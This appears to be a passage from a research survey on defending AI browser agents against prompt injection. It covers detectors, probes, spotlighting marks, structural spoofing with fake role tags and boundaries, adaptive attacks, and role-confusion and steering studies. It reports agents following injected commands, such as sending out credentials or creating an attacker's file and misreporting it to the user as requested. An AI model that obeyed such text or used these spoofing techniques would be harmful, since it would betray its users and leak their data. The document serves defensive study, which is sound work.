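Many attacks look suspicious only in relation to the rest of the page. A form asking for a home address is normal at a shop's checkout but odd beneath a news article. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-step detector based on this observation. The first step extracts parts of the page that attackers are likely to use, such as forms, comments, emails and pop-ups. It finds most of them by searching for patterns in the page's code, but uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for pop-ups because their code varies so much.

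In the second step, GPT-4o compares each part with a shortened version of the page. It checks whether the part duplicates an existing element, repeats a request the page has already made, pressures the reader, or asks for sensitive data without a good reason. If any part fails, WebSentinel flags the page and identifies that part. A context builder could then remove a flagged comment and keep the rest of the discussion.

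Wang and colleagues tested WebSentinel on 3,698 pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages. It classified 99.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best existing method. It missed at most 1.2% of the pages from any attack and flagged between 0.3% and 1.4% of the clean pages in each category.

GPT-4o detected attacks much more accurately when it could compare each extracted part with its page. Without the page, the share of attacks it missed in the largest set rose from 1.2% to 49.7%, and false alarms on the matching clean pages rose from 1.3% to 54.8%.

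These figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Wang and colleagues wrote the extraction rules around the same five attacks they used in the test. For instance, one rule searches for the browser function that one attack uses to alter pixels. An attack in another part of the page might never reach the second step.

One test of WebSentinel used an automated attacker that revised its text up to 20 times. The detector's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%, and attack success fell from 64% without the detector to 6% with it. The test covered only one of the five attacks, the one with 144 pages, and ended after the agent's next action.

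Wang and colleagues also tested the released version of BrowseSafe. It missed 7% and 10% of the pages from two of the attacks, but between 74% and 89% from the other three. Those three use deceptive forms, pop-ups and altered pixels, and many of their pages contain no explicit instruction. The pixel attack is an unfair test, since Zhang and colleagues did not design BrowseSafe to handle images. The results for forms and pop-ups show that a detector can learn to catch some kinds of attack and still miss most pages from others.

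Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found the same problem across 15 detectors after setting each one's threshold to give 1% false alarms and comparing results on different benchmarks. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a collection of emails, tables and code questions, but only 2.1% of those in the output of an agent's tools. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless agent tasks. The texts it flagged included a message confirming a password change.

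Liu traced PIGuard's high score to its training data, which included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark. The detector that scored best on agents' tool output had also been trained on that kind of text. Developers of browser agents should therefore test a detector on pages in the exact form their agent receives, rather than rely on its score on another kind of text.

### Hidden-state probes

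As a model processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the input. If an agent's hidden states reveal an injection, a probe could flag it before the agent acts, without running a second large model.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and added one injection to each, as a banner in the screenshot, an entry in the accessibility tree or text in a tool's output. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked step above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the banner probe scored 0.998.

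To find out what the probe had learned, the researchers replaced the banner's malicious words but kept its position, font and colour. A good attack detector would still distinguish the malicious banner from each substitute.

| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
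| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished gibberish from clean pages as well as it distinguished attacks from clean pages, but it could not reliably tell gibberish from attacks. It had mostly learned to recognise banners containing text, so as a filter it would probably flag many cookie notices and advertisements. It may have responded partly to meaning, given its score of 0.718 for harmless instructions, but the researchers tried only five such instructions.

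A different control showed that the text tests could be passed without any understanding of the injection. The probe scored 0.705 on the accessibility tree and 0.771 on tool output. A classifier that never saw the text scored a perfect 1.000 on both, using only the step number, session length, input length and the difference in length from the clean version. Every injection made the input longer, so that difference was enough to identify it. A real agent has no clean copy to compare with, so this classifier is useless in practice.

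The study used one main model and only 20 test sessions, and it did not measure whether the injections changed the agent's actions. Its results show why a test of any detector needs harmless examples that look like attacks, such as the distractors in BrowseSafe's benchmark, but they don't show that probes fail in general.

### False alarms when injections are rare

Attacks make up a large share of most benchmarks, roughly half in some. On the web, nearly every page is harmless, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate flags many more harmless pages than attacks.

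Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. An agent service that reads a million pages will encounter 100 injections, and the detector will flag 99 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless pages, or 9,999, which is about 100 false alarms for each injection it catches. In the next table, recall stays at 99% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

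| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 1 |

Better recall would hardly help, because the detector misses only one injection. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold before half the alarms were correct. The tests of WebSentinel and BrowseSafe are too small to measure a rate that low. At a rate of 0.01%, a detector would raise on average one false alarm per 10,000 harmless pages, and WebSentinel's test had only 1,252.

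Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated the same effect for a detector with an F1 above 0.98. When one input in ten is an attack, 89.3% of its alarms are correct, but only 7.0% are when attacks make up one input in a thousand. They tested prompts, not web pages, but the arithmetic is the same.

How often a detector raises false alarms also depends on the kind of harmless text it checks. Shire and Kim's detector flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, so a similar detector might block many of the pages that a user researching prompt injection wants to read. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect using records of agents' behaviour, 2% of which involved attacks. One detector's precision, the share of flagged records that did involve attacks, was 11.7% when the other records were ordinary and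 3.9% when they were all harmless cases that resembled attacks.

False alarms add up over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 18%, so it matters how flagged pages are handled. Zhang and colleagues replace a flagged page with a notice, so that the agent can try something else and tell the user. They also suggest sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model. Chrome masks unrelated iframes based on where their content comes from, so it doesn't have to judge whether the text is suspicious.

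### Newer detectors and revised attacks

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published BrowseSafe++, a larger benchmark with 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read. A detector or a keyword search had flagged about 1.09 million pages, but a panel of three AI models classified only 5.3% of them as containing real injections, which illustrates the base-rate problem. Every injection had to appear in a screenshot, so the benchmark under-represents hidden text.

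OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the harmless pages, depending on their format. A new version of the researchers' own detector, with under a billion parameters, had a higher F1 than GPT-6 Astra in all three formats. It flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages when they were given as HTML, 5.8% as accessibility trees and 7.4% as Markdown.

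The researchers also gave 15 models the same pages as part of a normal task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model had flagged the same page when asked only to look for attacks. So a model that can recognise an injection may still follow it while working. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step and let ordinary software act on the result.

Finally, they tested how well the new detector protected an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times. The table gives results for the same 1,024 tasks.

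| Measure | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completed the task with no attack present | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, so it is useful against text that attackers copy from one site to another. It slowed attackers who could keep trying but did not stop them, and it reduced the share of ordinary work the agent completed by almost seven percentage points. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 848 were on pages it had classified as harmless. A context builder therefore has to treat text that passes its filters as untrusted too.

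## Marking page text as untrusted

The text that remains after filtering still comes from strangers, so many context builders mark it before it reaches the model. They alter the text or put something around it, then add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions that explains the mark and tells the model not to obey the marked text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this approach spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* and described three versions: delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Another method, task repetition or "sandwiching", leaves the page text unchanged and repeats the user's request after it.

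### How the methods work

| Method | What the builder does | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts one marker before the text and another after it | Keep track of where the marked text starts and ends, and ignore instructions in between |
| Datamarking | Inserts a symbol throughout the text | Read past the symbol, and treat any text that contains it as data |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a code such as base64 | Decode the text accurately without obeying it |
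| Task repetition | Repeats the user's request after the text | Put the repeated request ahead of anything the page asked for |

On Saxton's fake council page, delimiting would leave the £52 unchanged and put markers above and below the page's text. Datamarking might replace every space with an unusual symbol, so even a short phrase from the middle of the page would contain the mark. If the page were encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols, the model would have to decode it to find the price.

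An agent reads many pages, so the builder has to mark the text of each one. In *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, delimiting adds one instruction to the system message and wraps every tool response in the same pair of markers. Task repetition adds a new user message after every tool response, so the context gets longer with each page.

If the instruction forbids the model to follow anything in marked text, the user can no longer ask the agent to work through a to-do list on a web page. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), a study of personal agents, rejects a blanket ban for this reason. When delimiting worked in that study, the agent told the user that an instruction had come from a file and asked whether to carry it out. When delimiting failed, the agent mistook the attacker's instruction for the user's, created the file the attacker wanted,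 and told the user it had done so "as requested".

### Results against fixed attacks

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents. Each contained a variation on one simple attack, meant to make the model drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the summary, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

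When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning alone made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. On a question-answering task with datamarking, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% against GPT-4. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and they had no tools that an attack could misuse.

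Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 performed well on most tasks with encoded text. Hines and colleagues recommend using at least datamarking, and encoding only with the most capable models. For a browser agent, a decoding mistake could mean a wrong price or a click on the wrong link. Base64 also makes the text a third longer.

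The researchers did not know why spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, offers an explanation based on a version that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, so the model may have failed to recognise the command rather than recognised it and respected the mark. Google's researchers expect this defence to work less well in some languages.

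Later tests with fixed attacks found smaller benefits. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) used injections written in the professional vocabulary of the surrounding document. Spotlighting reduced their success rate from 14.4% to 6.7% on Claude Haiku, but on a Llama model the rate went from 22.2% to 23.3%. Each rate came from only 90 trials.

Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, ran a similar test on 122 tasks with real documents, including company filings and medical abstracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injection in 25.4% of cases without a defence and in 18.9% with either spotlighting or task repetition. This difference of eight cases was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for the number of defences compared. The agent completed about as much of its ordinary work with the marks as without them.

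### Synthetic markers

A synthetic marker is text or an attribute in a page that imitates a label, role tag or notice from the agent's own software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, calls this technique structural spoofing. Developers train models to give weight to system and user tags, so text in the same format can gain some of their authority. The survey's examples include fake role labels, fake section boundaries and fake output from trusted tools.

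False boundaries are a particular problem for delimiting. If a page contains text that looks like the closing marker, the model may treat what follows as if it came from outside the page. Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiting because an attacker who learns the agent's instructions can copy its markers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked teams in a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant often included imitation role tags in their emails.

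A synthetic marker can also cause harm without giving the model an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies page text that imitates trusted data, such as a button's identifier or the name of a comment's author. The attacks made three web agents, including Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, click on elements that an attacker had chosen. The agents were still trying to do the user's task, but they were acting on false information about the page. Across six models tested on web page DOM data, these attacks succeeded between 33.3% and 100% of the time.

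Labelling the whole page as untrusted doesn't solve this problem, because the label also covers text the agent has to rely on. In an accessibility tree, the agent's software writes the number that identifies a button, while the site writes the button's name. The agent needs the number to click the right button, so a single line can contain both trusted and untrusted text.

### Who can set a mark

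A mark is reliable only if it is based on where the text came from. The context builder can set such a mark because it fetched the page. A notice in the page claiming that the content is verified or comes from the user is only as reliable as the page's author. The same applies to HTML attributes and comments, even if they use the context builder's terms.

A site's operator sometimes has information that the builder lacks, such as which paragraphs visitors wrote. The builder could use the site's labels to give those paragraphs less trust, but should never use them to give any text more. A dishonest operator could label a genuine warning as a visitor's comment, but could just as easily delete the warning.

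### Making marks harder to imitate

Builders can reserve strings for their own marks and remove or rewrite them wherever they occur in a page. Hines and colleagues suggest using a Unicode character set aside for private use, since ordinary text should not contain it. In the second phase of the email contest, the organisers removed special tokens from incoming emails.

Removing exact copies of a boundary marker from a page leaves approximate ones. SQL injection works only if the attacker's text exactly matches the syntax the database expects, so a program can prevent it by escaping reserved characters, or rewriting them so that the database reads them as ordinary text. Choi and colleagues found that language models, by contrast, often took escaped or malformed characters for real boundaries. On data in JSON, a common format for tool output, their attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases,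 depending on the model. A builder could delete everything that resembles a boundary, but this would damage many pages about programming.

The builder can also generate a new random marker each time the model runs. If the builder picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing the marker. With five characters from a set of 32, that is about 1 in 34 million. A leaked marker also won't work on the next run. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues recommend putting random symbols at random positions, because a simpler version replaces spaces, and an attacker can write text without them.

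Random markers stop an attacker from copying the real boundary, but the attacker can still invent another that the model treats as real. An attack may also work without a fake boundary if its request looks like part of the user's task.

*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes cryptographically signing the labelled segments of a prompt. An attacker cannot forge a signature without the private key, so software can check who applied a label. But a signed label still works only if the model gives it more weight than the text it labels.

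A builder can also keep the mark outside the text, for instance by sending the page as a separate message with the tool role. This separation is only partial, because the role tag joins the same sequence of tokens as the page. Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals and voices over the same line. Some callers imitated the control tones to make free calls, and the networks eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. The researchers would like a similar channel for language models but see no straightforward way to build one with current architectures.

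Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from their contest on newer models, delivering the emails as tool messages. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5, although nobody had adapted them to either model. *LTBD* (2026) goes beyond role tags by using delimiters learned in training.

### Results against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested delimiting and task repetition against a fixed attack and an adaptive one. The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as office work and travel planning. Each scenario paired a user's task with an attacker's. The fixed attack used a standard template from the benchmark. In the adaptive attack, another language model wrote injections and revised them based on the agent's responses, up to 800 times per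 scenario.

According to the paper's summary, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The results for individual models vary more. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the adaptive attack's.

| Model | No defence | Delimiting | Task repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
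| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist prompt injection. Its rate was only 5% even without a mark, so most of the resistance came from the model. GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the 95% figure. Delimiting reduced the adaptive attack's success against it from 75% to 47%, though the researchers believe a larger search would have succeeded more often. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before a success rose only from 13 to 14 with either defence.

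Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against delimiting and 178 against task repetition. Both defences can therefore fail, but the counts depend on how many attempts people made, so they don't show which defence is stronger.

The contest also compared success rates on the same task with and without each defence. With delimiting, the share of successful submissions fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share rose in four of the six model configurations. Task repetition had similarly mixed results. These results are weak evidence that marking makes agents less safe, because each comparison used a single scenario and the participants varied in skill, but they suggest that any benefit is too small or inconsistent to rely on.

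Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to stop these attacks, because the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Similarly, in the email tests by Cao and colleagues, more attacks succeeded when the attacker's request resembled the agent's own work.

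The exact rates may not apply to current models, because all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier and developers have since released several newer generations. But some newer models are still vulnerable to persistent attackers, as Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed. Nasr and colleagues tested only delimiting, the version of spotlighting that its inventors advise against.

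#### Datamarking in the email contest

The email contest tested a stronger version that used both delimiters with random endings and datamarking, which replaced each space with a short random string. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and attracted 839 participants, who had to write an email that would make the assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew how each defence worked, but not the exact markers, and could submit as many attempts as they liked.

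On the last of the contest's four levels, the attack also had to extract a figure from another email. The table gives the share of teams attempting that level against GPT-4o-mini that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Delimiters and datamarking | 52.9% |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
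| All of them together | 16.6% |

More than half of the teams got past the marks, but this took many attempts, and fewer than 1% of all submissions in the first phase succeeded. The table has no row for an undefended assistant, so it does not show how much protection the marks added. The marks contributed to the strongest defence, but the experiment does not show how much of the protection came from them and how much from the detectors.

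The other model in the contest, Microsoft's Phi-3, seemed much safer with marks. Almost no attacks succeeded against it when the context contained many emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 could not process the complicated formatting, so it may also have failed at its ordinary work. A test of marking therefore has to measure both how often the agent resists attacks and how well it does its job. Both contest models date from 2024.

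### Dongol's worst-case result

No experiment can try every possible attack, so even a very low success rate does not rule out a better one. Dongol (2026) addressed this problem with computer-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. He modelled agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted, and compared each with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Under his definition, an agent is secure if an injection cannot make it reveal any secret that the reference agent would not reveal.

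In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent has access to her account number and can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an attacker's web address with the account number attached. If the agent obeys, the attacker learns the number. The task doesn't require fetching any pages, and the reference agent never does, so the injection alone causes the leak.

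Dongol then adds spotlighting. He represents the mark as any function that gives different results for different texts, so that no information is lost and the original can always be recovered. His model also lets the attacker choose how the language model interprets what it reads. Call the original interpretation *parse*, so that *parse*(email) is the command to fetch the attacker's address. The attacker can choose a new interpretation that first removes the mark:

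*new*(*x*) = *parse*(*mark*⁻¹(*x*))

When the agent reads the marked email, *new*(*mark*(email)) equals *parse*(email), so the model issues the same command as before. This works for every such mark, however long or random, because the attacker chooses the interpretation after the mark is fixed. A mark that loses a little information would not help much either. For instance, datamarking can turn spaces and line breaks into the same symbol, but the instruction stays readable.

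Dongol also proves that the agent is secure if the model does not follow instructions in text marked as untrusted, but he notes that his framework cannot establish whether a real model meets this condition. He finds the same limit for a sanitiser, a program that rewrites untrusted text to remove instructions. A sanitiser works only if the model treats nothing in the rewritten text as an instruction, so no sanitiser would work with a model that treated every text as an instruction.

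A real attacker can choose what a page says but not how the model interprets it. The proof shows that some possible model would ignore the mark, but not how likely Claude or Gemini is to ignore it. It also cannot rank marks, because it would apply equally to one that cut attack success from 50% to 3% and one that did nothing.

The formal result also doesn't cover attacks that cause harm without revealing a secret, or agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, as many browser agents do. The argument about undoing a mark doesn't seem to depend on either restriction, but Dongol has not proved it for those cases. He does prove a guarantee for taking tools away from an agent when it first reads untrusted text, and that guarantee holds even if the model ignores the mark.

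## Why models act on text they were told not to trust

A trust label leaves the page's text in the model's input, so the text can still affect the output. The adaptive attacks on delimiting showed how often a model follows instructions on the page despite the label. Researchers have two main explanations. The model may misidentify who wrote the text, or it may identify the source correctly but give the text too much priority.

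### Noninterference

In computer security, a program has the property of noninterference if changing its untrusted input can never change what it does. For a browser agent, let *u* stand for everything trusted in the context (the user's request, the developer's instructions and the trust label), *p* for the page's text, and *A*(*u*, *p*) for what the agent does next. Noninterference means that for any two texts *p* and *q*:

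*A*(*u*, *p*) = *A*(*u*, *q*)

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so for them the equation has to compare the probabilities of each action.

No useful browser agent can keep untrusted page text from affecting its answers and actions. If a council's website raised the price of a bin subscription from £52 to £61, an agent asked for the price would have to change its answer, and an agent told to subscribe only below £60 would have to decide against subscribing.

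A more realistic requirement lets the page affect the agent only through the information that the task calls for. Write *f*(*u*, *p*) for that information, which here is the price:

if *f*(*u*, *p*) = *f*(*u*, *q*), then *A*(*u*, *p*) = *A*(*u*, *q*)

A hidden request to email a file doesn't change the £52 price, so an agent that meets this requirement behaves as if the request weren't there. The agent would still repeat a false price. Strictly, warning the user about the hidden request also breaks the requirement, so a builder would want to allow warnings as an exception.

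The hard part is determining *f*, because a general-purpose agent has to work it out from each request, whereas a programmer who writes code to read one price field fixes it in advance. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email from outside a company that asks when its next model will be released. The assistant's standing instructions forbid sharing project details with outsiders. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants it to reply to them, the assistant has to respond to the question and notice that answering it would break its instructions. The email is the same in both cases, so a label that records only where it came from is not enough to determine how the assistant should use it.

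### Role confusion

Role tags are supposed to mark whose text a model is reading. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer this largely from other cues, such as the style of the text or a claim about who is speaking. An attacker controls those cues and can give text some of the user's authority by making it sound like the user's. The paper calls this role confusion.

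They measured it by training role probes, which predict a token's role from the model's hidden states. Ordinary conversations would be poor training material because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user. A probe trained on them could learn to detect the style instead of the tags, much as Li and colleagues' probe learned to recognise banners instead of attacks.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of non-conversational web text for each model and put each passage in five different sets of tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden states. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. The probe gives each token a probability for each role, and the researchers call the probability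 of the user role "Userness".

The researchers first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 83% without the tags, which the probe should have needed to identify reasoning, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation in user tags. Nothing in the probe's training had linked reasoning with a style, so they conclude that the model represents text that sounds like a role in much the same way as text tagged with that role.

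Position also affected whether text registered as system text in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of the input registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly tagged system message registered as about 5% system text when it was placed 100 tokens in.

The test closest to a browser agent's situation used 200 real conversations. The researchers measured how the users' messages registered in user tags and then in tool tags, where a web page's text would normally arrive.

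| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Probability of tool role in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in tool tags was 76% to 88%, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than in user tags. It would have been close to zero if the tags determined how models read text.

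The researchers then tested whether Userness predicts successful attacks. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and a file of simulated credentials, and asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page. The page always contained the same hidden command, surrounded by one of 212 framings, many of which claimed a role for the text. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone, not the framing. Across 1,000 trials, the agent sent the file to an outside server in 2% of those with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness, which may partly explain why synthetic markers work.

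### Testing the causal claim

Because the command never changed, these trials show that the framing affects both Userness and the agent's behaviour. They don't show that the change in Userness causes the change in behaviour, since a framing could make the command more persuasive in some other way and raise Userness as a side effect.

Ye and colleagues partly address this with a logistic regression that estimates how the odds of success vary with Userness when the claimed role stays the same. The coefficient for Userness is 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 (*e*^0.601). Userness therefore predicts success better than the claimed role alone. But framings that claim the same role still differ in layout and punctuation, which could affect the agent directly.

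A separate attack on reasoning models succeeded far more often when its text imitated the model's own reasoning than when it made the same argument in ordinary prose. This is good evidence that style affects behaviour, though here too the researchers changed the text, and the role reading changed with it.

One of their comparisons suggests that high Userness is not enough for an attack to succeed. In 100 attacks with ordinary injections, gpt-oss-20b tried to send out the file 26% of the time. The other models did so 0% to 2% of the time, including gpt-oss-120b, whose Userness in tool tags was almost as high. The two measurements used different texts, so the comparison is loose. The researchers think models resist familiar attacks by memorising their patterns and will fail against new ones. Even if they are right, something besides the role the model assigns to the text decides whether it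 obeys.

#### Editing the hidden states

A more direct test is to edit the hidden states as the model reads, without changing the text. Researchers look for a direction, a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in a hidden state, that corresponds to treating text as the user's, and they add or subtract it. If role confusion causes injections to succeed, shifting the hidden states for a page's text away from the user role should make the model less likely to obey that text.

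Russinovich (2026) tried this in *CounterSteer*. On gpt-oss-20b, he reproduced the link between Userness and injection success, and edits along the user–tool direction changed how often the model followed injections. Such edits did not change how often Qwen3-30B, another of the four models that Ye and colleagues had probed, followed them. The role reading therefore seems to be a cause of injection success in gpt-oss-20b, but at most a correlate of it in Qwen3-30B.

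Russinovich had more success with directions based on behaviour. He took the average difference between a model's hidden states when it followed an injection and when it resisted, then subtracted this direction from every token of tool output. On five open models, attack success on unseen test cases fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. Adding the direction raised attack success on four of the models, and the fifth was already obeying the injections every time. Random directions never raised it. This is strong evidence that an internal state controls whether a model follows injected text, but that state need not represent the text's source.

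The edit was much weaker against attacks that keep the agent's action legitimate but change one detail, such as the recipient of a message. An adaptive search found a successful attack in 13 of 18 such cases. In these cases, Russinovich's probes could detect the model's decision only at the point where the model wrote the altered detail, not in the untrusted text. How the model processes the page may therefore not explain these attacks at all.

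*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a model such edits take effect. A model computes its hidden states in layers, each building on the one before. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a user wanted a command carried out or only summarised. To rule out clues from formatting, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training. The probes still scored an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that saw only length, position and punctuation did no better than chance.

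The researchers then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the hidden state that lay along the role direction. Swapping it between layers 8 and 16 of the Qwen model never changed which tool the model chose, but swapping it between layers 18 and 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. A probe could read the role in earlier layers than those where editing it made much difference, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found.

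The swap is weaker evidence about injections, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests. The change along the "role" direction must have included information about which tool to call. In a separate test, editing along the same direction cut attack success from 46% to 26% on the Qwen model, but had no clear effect on a smaller version. All of these models date from 2024.

#### What a linear probe can miss

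Role probes are linear, meaning that they add up the numbers in a hidden state with fixed weights, so they can miss information that the model stores in another form. The low tool readings in the table show that tool tags had little effect along the directions the probes learned from neutral web text. The model could still have stored information about the tag elsewhere. A probe trained on user-style text in both user and tool tags might recover that information.

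The evidence for role confusion is also narrow. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The 1,000 agent trials used one command and one model, which was the most susceptible of those they had tested to ordinary injections.

### Recognising an injection and resisting it

A model can identify an injection and follow it anyway. Khodayari and colleagues saw this in six of their summarising runs. In some, the model warned about the instruction but still followed it, returning the specified output or switching to German.

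Such cases were rare in that test, where the only task was to write a summary. Models pointed out an injection in 838 of the 5,200 runs and complied in 0.7% of those. They complied in 75 of the about 3,700 other runs with usable output, or 2%. The real difference is probably larger, because in some of these other runs the instruction never reached the model.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on models' hidden states to predict whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were absent from the probes' training data. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979.

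The analysis covered the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, at 634 points where the agent had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. In 298 cases (47%), the model's reasoning identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 196 (31%), its reasoning never mentioned the risk.

Dong and colleagues then added a short passage of cautious reasoning to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. They see the passage as linking the model's internal detection of an injection to its actions. But adding the passage at every turn gave almost the same protection (3.6% and zero). The passage therefore provided most of the protection, and the probe's main benefit was to reduce interference with ordinary tasks.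 Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of those tasks when the probe controlled the passage and 54.3% when the passage was always present. When Russinovich tested this defence against an adaptive attacker, the model often carried out the attack even with the cautious passage in its reasoning.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found that a model's internal signals for recognizing an attack differ from those for being influenced by it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and sorted the attacks by whether the model had complied. They then measured how well several internal signals separated each group from 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUC for three of these signals.

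| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

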